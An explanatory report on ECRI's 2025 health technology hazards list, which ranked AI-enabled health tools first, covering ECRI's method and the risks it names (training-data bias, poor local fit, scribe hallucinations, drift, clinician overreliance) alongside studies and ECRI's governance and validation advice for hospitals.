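# ECRI's 2025 health technology hazards report and its first-place ranking of artificial intelligence

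## How ECRI makes its hazard list, and how AI rose on it from 2021 to 2024

ECRI is a US nonprofit that tests medical devices, investigates accidents in hospitals and advises healthcare providers on safety. Since 2008 it has published the Top 10 Health Technology Hazards, an annual list of the dangers from devices and software that it thinks deserve the most attention in the coming year. In December 2024 it put "Risks with AI-enabled health technologies" at the top of the list for 2025. Artificial intelligence had been on three of the previous four lists, never higher than fifth.

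An AI model is a program that learns its behavior from examples, called training data, instead of following rules written by a programmer. For instance, a model that marks suspicious spots on chest X-rays has processed many earlier X-rays labeled with doctors' findings, and it applies the patterns in them to a new patient's image. A large language model (LLM) produces text in response to a prompt. ChatGPT and similar chatbots run on LLMs. In *Top 10 Health Technology Hazards for 2026* (2026), ECRI describes the chatbots' answers as predictions from large datasets, made without genuine comprehension. The broadest term, "AI-enabled health technology," covers any device or software used in healthcare that relies on an AI model, including scheduling software that regulators do not treat as a medical device.

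### Who pays ECRI

According to ECRI's *About Us* page, the organization has its origins in the death of a four-year-old boy in 1963. He died when a defibrillator failed while Joel Nobel, who had pleaded for repairs, was an emergency-room intern. ECRI opened in 1968 as the Emergency Care Research Institute, and its device-testing laboratory also grew out of the boy's death.

ECRI gets almost all its revenue from what it sells. ProPublica's *Emergency Care Research Institute* page, which collects the organization's tax filings, shows revenue of $80.4 million in 2024, 97% of it from program services and none from contributions. ECRI spent $83.2 million that year. Its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2022 lists $54.3 million from research programs, memberships and publications, and $20.3 million from technical assistance, which includes accident investigations, help for equipment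 buyers and evidence reports for government agencies. Only members of certain programs can see the results of ECRI's device evaluations. ECRI also used to sell hospitals price comparisons on nearly 2 million supplies. In April 2026 it spun out its spending and recall management business into a new company, Staritas, with an investment from the private equity firm Accel-KKR. The parties did not disclose the terms, according to Fierce Healthcare's *ECRI spins out healthcare supply chain division into Staritas*.

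ECRI's claim to independence rests on rules that it dates to 1971. ECRI's *Conflict of Interest* statement rules out grants, gifts, finder's fees and consulting projects from device and drug companies, and advertising from anyone. Employees may not own shares in such companies, and ECRI checks their federal tax returns to make sure. (Its president since 2018, Marcus Schabacker, came from the device and drug maker Baxter, where he was chief scientific officer.)

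These strict rules address the obvious danger that a manufacturer could buy a favorable verdict, but they don't remove ECRI's own commercial interest. Hospitals pay ECRI for guidance on the hazards it ranks, so its free list also advertises its paid guidance. That is a reason to look closely at how ECRI makes its lists, though it is not evidence that sales decided the order of any of them.

The hazards report comes in a free and a paid form. Anyone can download the executive brief, which summarizes each hazard in a page or less. The full report, for members, adds detailed descriptions and step-by-step recommendations. Non-members know the 2025 edition through the brief, ECRI's announcements and webcasts, and the press.

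### From nomination to list

ECRI defines a hazard as a fault in a device or system, a feature of its design, or a way of using it that might put patients or users at risk. Miliard quotes this definition in *A new risk atop ECRI's annual health tech hazards list*, his article on the 2025 edition. A hazard need not have harmed anyone or involve a broken device. A program that works exactly as its makers intended is a hazard if doctors are likely to trust it too much. ECRI lists only generic hazards, meaning risks that belong to a type of technology and not to one supplier's product, so AI's first place is not a finding against any particular system.

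ECRI described its selection process in detail in its 2026 brief. Advisory Board's *ECRI names the 10 biggest health technology hazards for 2025* gives the same steps and criteria for the 2025 list, and Advisory Board (2022) described much the same procedure.

ECRI's engineers, scientists, clinicians and safety analysts start the list by nominating topics based on their work investigating incidents, testing devices in the laboratory, observing hospitals and reading the literature. They also talk to clinicians, equipment managers, purchasing staff, administrators and suppliers. They consider thousands of reports of medical device problems sent to ECRI's free, confidential Problem Reporting Network, as well as incident data that hospitals share with ECRI's federally certified patient safety organization.

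Reviewers from ECRI's programs and affiliates, and from outside the organization, then each pick a top ten. According to ECRI's *Top 10 Health Tech Hazards for 2023*, an internal committee goes over the votes, debates the merits of each topic and settles the final ten. Later accounts leave out this step. Throughout the process, ECRI weighs six factors, which its 2026 brief presents as questions.

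| Criterion | What ECRI asks |
|---|---|
| Severity | How likely is the hazard to cause serious injury or death? |
| Frequency | How likely is it to occur, and does it occur often? |
| Breadth | Will many facilities face it, or will its effects spread to many people? |
| Insidiousness | Is it hard to recognize, and could it set off further errors before anyone notices? |
| Public profile | Is publicity likely, have the media covered it, and have regulators or accrediting agencies taken it up? |
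| Preventability | Can anyone take practical steps now to prevent it or reduce the risk? |

Preventability is compulsory. Any one of the other five can be enough to put a topic on the list.

ECRI explains how it picks the ten hazards more clearly than how it ranks them. For the 2022 list, ECRI (2021) invited members to a webcast, asked them to vote on which topics affected them most, and told them their answers would help determine the final ranking. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Dangers of AI tops health tech hazards list for 2025* (2024) also names member surveys among the sources of the 2025 list, but Advisory Board's account of the method doesn't include them. If members helped determine the 2025 order, AI's first place partly reflects what was worrying hospitals.

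### What a first place means

ECRI states that the list reflects its "judgment about which risks should be given attention now", and that its topics are not necessarily the problems people report most often or those with the gravest consequences. The sixth hazard on the 2025 list is anesthesia machines that hospitals can configure to start every operation with a lower alarm limit of zero, which in effect switches the alarm off. According to the summary of the list in the trade magazine TechNation, ECRI had investigated numerous incidents with unsafe default limits, some of which ended in brain damage or death. The AI entry in the same summary cites no incidents, only a potential for preventable harm and the conditions that would cause it. On that evidence, a ranking by known injuries would have put the alarms above AI.

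Any one of ECRI's criteria can be enough to put a topic on the list, and one of them is public profile. A topic could therefore in principle be listed because it is in the news, and few topics were in the news more than AI in 2024. This criterion fits the list's purpose, which is to help hospitals and manufacturers decide what to work on first, because a hospital has to work on AI if its accreditor and local newspaper are both asking about it. It would not suit a list meant to uncover neglected dangers. In its account of the 2023 list, ECRI described the same factor as the potential for reputational harm if a hazard goes unaddressed, which also fits that purpose but means that ECRI is partly weighing risk to the institution rather than to the patient.

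ECRI's public accounts of the process do not give weights for the six factors, so it is hard to tell how much publicity affected AI's ranking. The list clearly does not just follow the headlines, since infusion tubing and adhesive tape are on it for 2025. AI first appeared on the list well before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 made the subject famous, so publicity cannot explain why ECRI began to list it. AI rose to fifth and then to first after that release, while press coverage and hospital use were both growing. Publicity may well have helped it reach first place, but growing use alone would have raised its standing on frequency and breadth.

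### From scanners to the whole hospital

The first of these entries covered only AI for diagnostic imaging. On 28 January 2021, ECRI's *Safety Leader Lists Provider Management of Medical Devices* (2021) ranked AI eighth in a list dominated by the pandemic and warned that imaging applications "may misrepresent certain patient populations". A model trained on scans of one kind of patient may do worse on another, and developers find large, high-quality datasets hard to obtain. PSQH's *Top 10 Medical Technology Hazards of 2021 Show Impact of Pandemic* quotes ECRI's advice to hospitals to verify that the training data adequately represented their own patients.

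AI was seventh on the 2022 list, for a different reason. An MRI or CT scanner collects measurements, and software computes an image from them. AI had begun to replace the standard software for this step, often with faster or better images, but TechNation's summary of the list warns of "potential instabilities and limitations". These can distort the image before a radiologist sees it. ECRI's *Artificial Intelligence Healthcare Resource Hub* says the distortion can "obscure or mimic clinical findings", so a tumor might disappear from the image or a harmless patch of tissue might look like one. The hub also has a timeline of AI's entries on the hazard lists.

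The 2023 list had no AI entry. Recalls of devices used at home came first, and the rest ranged from defective single-use devices to burns from electrosurgery. ECRI cautions against reading much into such an absence, because most hazards that drop off the list persist, and other hazards seemed more pressing that year.

AI returned in fifth place on the 2024 list, with a different focus. ECRI's *Challenges with home-use medical devices for patients and caregivers* (2024), the 31 January release that announced the list, called the hazard "Insufficient governance of AI in medical technologies". Governance means how a hospital decides which AI tools to adopt, who is responsible for them and who checks that they keep working. *ECRI's Top 10 Health Technology Hazards Report*, a May 2024 summary in the trade outlet HealthManagement, mentions reports that AI had contributed to harm or given misleading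 results. It adds that hospitals often cannot see how a model reaches its output or what data it learned from, which makes its performance hard to assess. ECRI wanted hospitals to run governance programs that begin before a tool is purchased and continue while it is in use.

In 2021 and 2022, ECRI warned about technical weaknesses in one department's software. In 2024 it warned about how hospitals managed AI of every kind, from workflow aids to diagnostic support. The 2025 entry is broader still. In its news release, *Artificial intelligence tops 2025 health technology hazards list*, ECRI explains that AI has spread from medical imaging to virtually every area of healthcare, including documentation and appointment scheduling, and that even systems not regulated as medical devices can profoundly affect patients.

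ECRI ranked different AI hazards in different years, so the move from eighth place to first does not show a steady rise of one hazard. The 2021 entry covered a specific problem, bias in imaging software, whereas the 2025 entry covers every risk from every AI tool in a hospital. A category that broad will rate highly on breadth and frequency almost by definition. The rise therefore reflects both the spread of the technology and how ECRI defined the category.

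### The list for 2025

ECRI released its 2025 list, the 18th edition, on 4 December 2024, the date that Advisory Board gives for both the list and the news release. The date of 5 December, which also circulates, belongs to the public webcast that ECRI held the next day. Either way it was early. The 2021 and 2024 lists had come out at the end of January, and ECRI had told readers beforehand that this one was "launching early". The ten hazards follow in ECRI's order, with short explanations based mainly on TechNation's summary:

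1. Risks with AI-enabled health technologies, from diagnostic software to appointment scheduling.
2. Unmet technology support needs for home care patients, who may have to operate ventilators, infusion pumps or dialysis machines themselves.
3. Vulnerable technology vendors and cybersecurity threats. An attack on an outside supplier of billing or records systems can cut a hospital off from services it needs, as the attack on the payments company Change Healthcare did in February 2024.
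4. Substandard or fraudulent medical devices and supplies, such as syringes and isolation gowns that do not work as intended.
5. Fire risk from supplemental oxygen, particularly outside the operating room, where staff are less alert to it.
6. Dangerously low default alarm limits on anesthesia units, which can keep staff from noticing that a patient is in trouble.
7. Mishandled temporary holds on medication orders, where staff fail to suspend a drug or forget to restart it.
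8. Poorly managed infusion lines, which can cause infections and, when they lie on the floor, falls.
9. Harmful medical adhesive products, which can tear or blister the skin.
10. Incomplete investigations of infusion system incidents, which leave a hospital unable to prevent the next one.

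## What the 2025 report said could go wrong with AI in healthcare

ECRI's executive brief, quoted at length in Digital Health Insights' *AI tops ECRI's 2025 list of health tech hazards* (2024), warns of biased training data, poor fit with local patients, made-up answers, performance that changes over time, and hospitals that don't manage their AI. It also warns against trusting a model too much. ECRI's public explanations describe how these problems arise and give examples, but don't include error rates.

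Independent studies fill part of that gap. They most strongly support ECRI's concerns that an AI system may not suit the place where it is used and that people may trust it too much. They also show that LLMs invent details in clinical notes and give different advice for medically identical patients, but researchers have mostly measured these errors in drafts and written test cases, before they could harm any patient.

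### Biased training data

A model trained on records of past care also learns from whatever was wrong with that care. If the records include few patients from some group, the model has few examples of how a disease looks in them. ECRI's *AI in Healthcare Applications and the Potential for Preventable Harm* gives the example of a model that is trained on a mostly white population and struggles to diagnose people of color, who then get the wrong treatment or get it late. Developers can also introduce bias through their choice of what a model predicts. If they use past spending as a measure of illness, people who could not get care will look healthier than they are.

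LLMs can be biased in ways that are harder to spot. In 2025 Mahmud Omar and colleagues gave nine of them 1,000 emergency department cases. They kept the medical facts fixed and varied only each patient's social description, in 32 ways, which produced more than 1.7 million answers. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* summarizes the results. The models recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessment more often for patients labeled Black, unhoused or LGBTQIA+ than for the reference group. They recommended mental health assessment about six to seven times as often for LGBTQIA+ patients as for other groups, and advanced imaging more often for patients with high incomes. All nine models showed these patterns.

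Since the medical facts were identical, the labels must have caused the differences. This is strong evidence of bias in the models but weaker evidence of harm to patients, because the patients were imaginary and no doctor reviewed the advice. According to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?*, the researchers had not yet measured the effect in real hospitals. In *New Model, Old Risks?*, Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025) tested the newer GPT-5 on 500 emergency cases and found no improvement over GPT-4o. On several measures, GPT-5 seemed worse.

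Two other studies found little bias. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) audited a widely used sepsis model in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* and found no sign that age, sex, race or ethnicity independently affected its accuracy. Doctors who checked AI-drafted notes in a California pilot, described below, reported bias in only 4 of 356. But they could have missed the kind of bias Omar's team found by comparing thousands of answers about matched patients, because a doctor reading one note about one patient has nothing to compare it with.

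### Patients who differ from the training data

A model trained on good data can still do badly at a hospital with patients who differ from those in the data. Francisco Rodriguez-Campos, a principal project officer at ECRI, said in its December 2024 webcast that the population a model was trained on must match the one the hospital wants to use it on, Healthcare Dive reported.

Part of the reason is arithmetic. In a hypothetical example, two hospitals each use the same test on 1,000 patients. The test has 90% sensitivity, meaning it detects the disease in 90% of people who have it, and 90% specificity, meaning it correctly clears 90% of those who don't.

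| | Disease in 10% of patients | Disease in 2% of patients |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 100 | 20 |
| Correct alarms | 90 | 18 |
| False alarms | 90 | 98 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 50% | about 16% |

The test is equally good in both hospitals, but five out of six alarms in the second are false. Patients there may get drugs or scans they don't need, and staff may learn to ignore alarms, including real ones.

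The best-known real case involves a model for predicting sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages organs and can kill within days. Epic Systems, a large US supplier of electronic health records, sold the model to hospitals, where it scored each patient's risk every 15 minutes. Researchers grade such models by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a patient who develops sepsis gets a higher score than one who does not. Random guessing would get 0.5 and a perfect model would get 1.

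Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reported an AUC of 0.63 across 38,455 hospitalizations at Michigan Medicine. The model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, even though it raised alerts on 18% of all hospitalized patients. Only 12% of those alerts were correct, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

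The model's lower AUC at Michigan had more to do with how Epic had defined sepsis than with Michigan's patients. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a doctor acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model had therefore learned to predict sepsis that doctors had already recognized. The AUC fell when the researchers used a definition closer to the government's and excluded scores recorded after a doctor had stepped in. The episode is a good reason to check a vendor's figures, but it doesn't show how much differences in local patients affect a model's performance.

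*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside tests of Epic's first sepsis model have produced AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. A 2026 study by Wong and colleagues tested Epic's second version on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems. All four had tuned the model on their own past patients, and the researchers used one definition of sepsis throughout. The new version beat the old one at all four, but its AUC still ranged from 0.82 at the University of Michigan to 0.92 at MetroHealth, a hospital in Cleveland that serves many poor patients. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan would have needed to set the alert at a score of 14 and Emory Healthcare in Atlanta at 37, so Michigan would have missed more cases with Emory's setting.

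At those settings, between 13% and 26% of the flagged patients had sepsis. Michigan had the lowest figure, 13%, compared with 20% at MetroHealth, even though sepsis was more common at Michigan (5.9% against 2.2%). This is the opposite of the pattern in the simple example above. The model wrongly flagged 17% of the patients without sepsis at Michigan and 4% at MetroHealth. Wong and colleagues suggest that major referral centers like Michigan treat more complicated patients, and that sepsis that begins in the hospital is harder to predict than sepsis that patients arrive with. Because accuracy also varies between hospitals, a hospital can't calculate its false alarms from its own disease rate and another hospital's accuracy figures.

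This is good evidence for ECRI's warning about fit. It is not evidence about deaths, which the study was not designed to measure.

### Hallucination

A hallucination is a false or misleading output that reads as if it were correct. Large language models produce likely text, which is not always true. In healthcare the risk is most immediate with AI scribes, which listen to a visit and draft the doctor's note. If the doctor doesn't notice an invented diagnosis or dose, it enters the patient's record, and the next clinician may act on it.

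*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports on a pilot of AI scribe software at the University of California, Davis. In July and August 2024, 31 doctors used the software for 7,545 notes and checked 356 of the drafts in detail. They found hallucinations in 11.5% of these drafts, omissions in 18%, and errors that could have caused serious harm if uncorrected in 5.3%. One draft included an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain, which the doctor had not proposed, and another wrongly stated that the patient had diabetes.

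The rates are rough because the doctors were volunteers who graded notes from their own visits. The rates also apply to drafts, which the doctors were supposed to correct. But among the 960 notes for which the vendor supplied editing data, doctors left 15% unchanged, though some of these presumably needed no changes.

Another study measured the rate per sentence, which makes it look far lower. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), who work for Tortus AI, a maker of such software, had doctors compare 450 AI-written notes with transcripts of the consultations. They found hallucinations in 1.47% of the sentences, and 44% of these could have changed a diagnosis or treatment. A typical note had about 29 sentences, so there were roughly four invented sentences for every ten notes. The results also depended greatly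 on the model's instructions. With one set, the model made four major hallucinations in 25 notes. A rewritten set reduced that to one, but an extra step in which the model first extracted the facts raised it to 25.

Published hallucination rates for medical summaries range from 1.47% to 61.6%, according to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for such studies. No single number therefore describes the hallucination rate of medical AI. Asgari and colleagues cite estimates that human notes contain at least one error and four omissions on average, which makes them a poor gold standard too. The evidence clearly supports ECRI's claim that hallucinations happen and can be dangerous. But the California pilot had no comparison group of notes written without AI, so it can't show whether scribes make records less accurate overall.

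### Drift and brittleness

Data drift is a change over time in patients, equipment or practice that makes a model less accurate. At an ECRI webcast in February 2025, which Rob Schluth summarized for TechNation, the panelist Christie Bergerson attributed it to changes in patient populations, imaging protocols, supporting equipment and workflows. For example, if a hospital starts using a lower radiation dose for its CT scans, the images become grainier, and a model trained on the old ones may begin to overlook small tumors. The software hasn't changed and still produces results as quickly as before, so staff have no obvious reason to suspect it. ECRI sees a particular risk in models that continue to learn from new data, because they can lose abilities they had at the start.

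Brittleness is a model's failure to adapt to unfamiliar conditions. It differs from drift mainly in speed, since a model may work well for years and then fail on the first patient with a new disease or an unfamiliar implant. A brittle model still gives an answer in such cases, where a person might notice something odd and ask a colleague.

ECRI publicly argues for these two risks without giving figures. Its reasoning is sound, and the sepsis research adds a complication. A model that warns of sepsis may prompt doctors to order more cultures and antibiotics, and researchers use those same orders to decide who had sepsis. The model can therefore change the data used to judge it and appear more accurate than it is. Wong and colleagues call this kind of drift a widely recognized problem with no standard solution. They found no significant change in sepsis rates after the new model came into use,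 which makes it less likely that the effect distorted their results.

### Overreliance

*AI Tagged as the Top Tech Hazard of 2025* (Wicklund, 2024) reports ECRI's "bottom line" that trusting a model too much and scrutinizing its output too little may lead to inappropriate care. Researchers call this automation bias. It is the most important risk in ECRI's account because a hallucination or biased recommendation usually reaches a patient only if a clinician fails to catch it. ECRI therefore writes that AI has great potential value, "but only if human decision-making remains at the core of the care process."

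An AI tool's good performance makes the problem worse, because clinicians who have seen it get a hundred cases right have little reason to check the next one. ECRI's panelists warned of this complacency.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues recreated the situation. They told 27 radiologists that a new AI product would suggest a category for each of 50 mammograms. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the very experienced. The product was fictional and its error rate was high, so the size of the effect may be different in a real clinic.

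A randomized trial in 2025 tested the same weakness with an LLM. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes how 44 doctors in Pakistan each diagnosed six written cases after 20 hours of training in how LLMs work and how to evaluate their output. Half could consult ChatGPT-4o's unaltered recommendations, while the other half could consult recommendations in which the researchers had planted errors for three of the six cases. Using the advice was optional, and about 70% of the doctors did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Doctors with error-free advice scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those with flawed advice. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points.

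Half of the second group's cases contained no planted error, so the damage on the other half was probably about twice the average. The trial was small and had no group working without ChatGPT, so it can't show whether the doctors would have done better without AI. It does show that training in AI did not protect them from the planted errors.

Studies of pathologists found smaller effects. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), experts estimated the share of tumor cells in tissue samples before and after seeing AI advice. They switched from a correct judgment to a wrong one in 38 of 560 assessments, about 7%, and from a wrong one to a correct one in 29. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which doctors adopted a harmful error from the model in only 12 of 5,264 observations, about 0.2%. The rate was low in large part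 because the model was wrong only 120 times. The 12 harmful cases were 10% of its errors.

Evidence from real clinics is also somewhat reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomized trial in which some patients used a chatbot before seeing a specialist. The specialists' notes on those patients were indistinguishable from their notes on others, which suggests that the doctors did not simply copy the chatbot's assessments. The trial included no planted errors, though, so it is a weaker test of what happens when the AI is wrong.

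The evidence for overreliance is strong, and it makes ECRI's condition harder to meet than it sounds. A hospital can require a doctor to approve every AI recommendation and still get the AI's mistakes if the doctor tends to agree with it. Showing the doctor the model's reasons may not help. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which visual explanations did not remove the harm from biased advice. It also cites a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors working with AI diagnosed better than doctors using conventional resources, but not clearly better than the AI alone. Human involvement is therefore not automatically a safeguard, though these results don't refute ECRI, since diagnosis on test cases is only part of care and somebody has to answer for the decision.

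### Failures of the hospital itself

The remaining causes on ECRI's list lie outside the model itself. A hospital with unrealistic expectations may give a tool a job it can't do. A hospital that never defined a goal can't tell whether the tool is succeeding, as Jillian Hillman of ECRI argued at the February webcast. Weak oversight lets drift continue unnoticed. Badly prepared data can ruin the output of a good model. If a patient's medication list is out of date, a program that checks for dangerous combinations will check the wrong drugs. Bad data can also lead administrative software, such as a scheduling tool, to put a patient in the wrong place in the queue and delay treatment.

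These failures are hard to count. ECRI's panelists noted that users may not realize that AI contributed to an accident, and then they won't report it as an AI problem. The lack of incident figures in ECRI's public texts is therefore weak evidence that incidents are rare.

The history of the Epic model is an indirect measure of oversight. Wong and colleagues write that health systems commonly adopt sepsis prediction tools without validating them internally. They also report, from Epic's figures, that more than 100 healthcare organizations were still using the first version of the model in August 2025, four years after the Michigan study and three years after Epic released a replacement.

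## What ECRI told hospitals to do: governance, validation and monitoring

ECRI advised hospitals to decide what they want from an AI tool before they buy it, test it on their own patients, compare it with the process it replaces, and keep checking it for as long as they use it. A hospital that had followed this advice would probably have noticed the weaknesses of Epic's first sepsis model without the Michigan study. But testing takes staff and data that many hospitals don't have, and a single hospital often has too few patients to find out whether a tool is biased.

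ECRI gives seven recommendations in its article on preventable harm from AI, and its panelists went into more detail at the February 2025 webcast. ECRI's 2024 position paper, *Harnessing AI for Better Health*, also has a seven-point plan. According to 24x7's *ECRI Launches Free AI Resource Hub*, the paper covers how to assess what a tool does, reduce bias and ensure clinical validation.

### Before buying

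A hospital should start with a problem and a measure of success. Its goal should be something like "miss fewer fractures in the emergency department" rather than "use AI in radiology", because staff can count missed fractures before and after the AI is introduced.

ECRI wants an AI governance committee to set these goals and oversee each tool throughout its life. The committee should include administrators, clinicians, IT specialists and others who know the work that the tool will change. *AI Safety in Health Systems* (Joyce, Economou and Silcox, 2026) adds that the people who oversee a tool should, if possible, not be the people who installed it. It also calls for a searchable inventory of the hospital's clinical AI tools that names who is accountable for each one, so that the committee knows which tools to oversee.

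ECRI tells hospitals to insist that vendors disclose the size, diversity and sources of their training data. Healthcare Dive reported that ECRI also wants hospitals to get a clear explanation of how the model works and figures for its performance under ideal conditions, which they can compare with their own results. The Epic case suggests that hospitals should also ask how the vendor decided who had the disease.

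Federal rules have helped hospitals get some of this information. MedTech Dive reported that a rule in force since January 2025 requires health IT companies to disclose how they validated their decision support tools and what they did to reduce bias, even if the tools are not medical devices. That help may not last, because a federal proposal that ECRI commented on in February 2026 would remove more than half of the certification criteria for health IT, including requirements on decision support. Yesil (2026), in *HHS AI Rule Shifts Evaluation Risk to Hospitals*, writes that deregulation lowers developers' costs and forces health systems to do their own vetting. A hospital that wants the figures would do well to require them in the purchase contract.

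The hospital then rates the clinical risk. According to Schluth's summary, Jim Martucci, a consultant on ECRI's webcast panel, described two factors. The first is the patient's condition, from non-serious to critical. The second is how large a role the AI's information plays in care, from informing a doctor to diagnosing or treating the patient. A tool that diagnoses strokes rates highest on both. Martucci also asked whether anyone can explain how the model works or whether users simply have to trust its answers.

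The two factors fit diagnostic software better than administrative software. A scheduling tool gives no clinical information, so it would get a low rating, although ECRI warns that such tools can affect care. A hospital should therefore also ask what happens to patients if the tool is wrong.

### Why FDA clearance is not enough

Martucci said regulatory clearance provides "some level of comfort" but gave two reasons not to rely on it: a model's performance can drift after review, and many AI products in hospitals are not legally medical devices, so the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) doesn't review them.

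The second gap is partly deliberate, because in 2016 Congress excluded some software that supports clinical decisions from the definition of a medical device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software*, revised in January 2026, is the current guidance on which software is excluded. According to *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance Refresh*, a summary by the law firm Katten, software is probably outside device regulation if it uses ordinary clinical information, offers options instead of commands, and shows its reasoning clearly enough for a clinician to evaluate it. Software that interprets images or signals, issues time-critical directives or doesn't make its logic visible is probably a device. A program that lists drug options for a diabetic patient, with the guideline behind each, would likely be exempt, but one that looks for tumors on a CT scan would not.

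The revision did little to change this. FDA removed a line that had kept software for time-critical decisions out of the exemption, but Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* notes that several of the agency's examples still treat such software as a device. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) also finds no fundamental deregulatory shift. ECRI's warning from December 2024 therefore still holds.

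The experiments on overreliance give good reason to doubt the exemption's assumption that a clinician who can see the software's reasoning will catch its mistakes. Joyce and colleagues say that documentation software, like many administrative tools, falls outside FDA's authority. It is also the most common use of AI in US hospitals. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) found that 73% of hospitals used AI scribes in 2025.

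Clearance is also weak evidence that a tool improves patients' health. Angus, Khera and colleagues write in *AI, Health, and Health Care Today and Tomorrow* that FDA has cleared more than 1,200 AI tools, most of them for medical imaging. They add that nobody has measured the health effects of many AI tools, because doing so is very hard or not required.

### Testing the tool on local patients

ECRI recommends that an independent body test a model on real-world data. Independence matters because the vendor wants to make a sale, and the department that chose the tool may not want to learn that it works poorly.

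For example, a hospital might test a new tool on the records of past patients, 50 of whom had the disease, and find that it detects 45 of them, or 90%. Because 50 is a small number, the tool's true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 79% to 96% (the 95% Wilson interval). That may be good enough for the hospital to go ahead.

Ten of the 50 patients belong to a minority group, and the tool finds only seven of them. The detection rate in this group is therefore 70%, with an interval from about 40% to 89%. With an interval this wide, the hospital can't tell whether the tool misses more than half of the group's cases or does about as well for them as for patients overall.

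The result is still suspicious. If the tool worked equally well for everyone, three or more of its five misses would fall in this group only about 5% of the time. But a hospital that also checks results by age, sex, language and insurance will fairly often find a gap like this by chance.

To settle the question, the hospital would need data from more patients. Narrowing the group's interval to about ten points on either side would require about 80 cases from the group instead of ten. If the group makes up a fifth of all patients and 2% of patients have the disease, the hospital would need records from about 20,000 patients to find that many cases. Staff would also need to know the true diagnosis of the patients whom the tool cleared, because the missed cases are among them.

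A small independent hospital can't pool records from many hospitals as a large health system can, so it might take years to see 80 such cases. *Gaps in artificial intelligence research for rural health in the United States*, a review of published studies, lists small samples among the obstacles to evaluating AI in rural care, along with a lack of money, technical infrastructure and dedicated staff. A small hospital can still check whether a tool works tolerably well for its patients as a whole, but it has to rely on others for evidence about bias.

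### Comparing it with what it replaces

Francisco Rodriguez-Campos of ECRI told the webcast audience to ask whether the AI works better than the previous process. A tool that misses 10% of fractures is an improvement if the doctors it assists used to miss 15%.

To judge whether an AI tool has helped, a hospital needs a baseline, a record of how well the old process worked. Rodriguez-Campos suggested measuring things like accuracy, turnaround time and cost before the tool arrives and tracking them afterwards. This is cheap and useful, but it can mislead. If the hospital hires two more radiologists in the same month, it may credit the AI with improvements that came from the extra staff.

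A randomized trial, such as Sweden's MASAI trial, avoids that problem. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers assigned almost 106,000 women to one of two kinds of breast cancer screening. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is standard in Sweden. In the other group, AI software gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists would read it, and marked suspicious areas for them. The trial therefore compared two complete screening processes that both included radiologists, rather than AI alone with a doctor.

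In earlier results, screening with AI found 29% more cancers and cut radiologists' reading work by 44%, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. But finding more cancers isn't always a benefit, because some would never have made the patient ill. The trial's main measure was therefore interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next screening is due. These cancers tend to be aggressive, and a good screening program has few of them.

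Gommers, Hernstrom and colleagues published the final results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. They found 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 without it (82 cases against 93). The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers had decided in advance to accept AI-supported screening as no worse if they could rule out an increase of 20% or more, and it narrowly met that standard. Lund University's headline, "Fewer missed cancer cases", matches the count, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

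The results for sensitivity are stronger. Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. For Swedish screening, the answer to Rodriguez-Campos's question is yes, since the new process found more cancers with much less work and no more false alarms. US hospitals can't assume the same answer, because one radiologist usually reads each mammogram there and there is no second reading to save.

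Few hospitals could run a trial like this, but they can look for one before they buy, check whether the care its control group received resembles their own, and compare their results with their baseline to see whether the benefit appears locally.

### Once the tool is in use

ECRI tells hospitals to train staff in what a model can and can't do. This is necessary but not a strong protection, since doctors in the Pakistani trial still followed planted errors after 20 hours of training.

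Monitoring means repeating the baseline measurements and watching for changes in the data, the model's behavior and patients' outcomes. Rodriguez-Campos also recommended looking for hallucinations and asking users whether the tool meets their needs. If accuracy falls after the hospital replaces a scanner, the committee should be able to see the drop in the figures before a patient is harmed.

The last of the seven recommendations is to keep a log of adverse events, and the webcast panel added near misses. Each entry should record how the AI was involved, what it predicted and what happened to the patient. Staff may not know that AI played a part, though. In ECRI's webcast poll, 7% of attendees knew of a case at their facility in which AI could have contributed to an incident that caused or might have caused harm. The figure is hard to interpret, because people who attend a webcast on AI risks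 are not typical hospital staff and they, too, will be unaware of some incidents.

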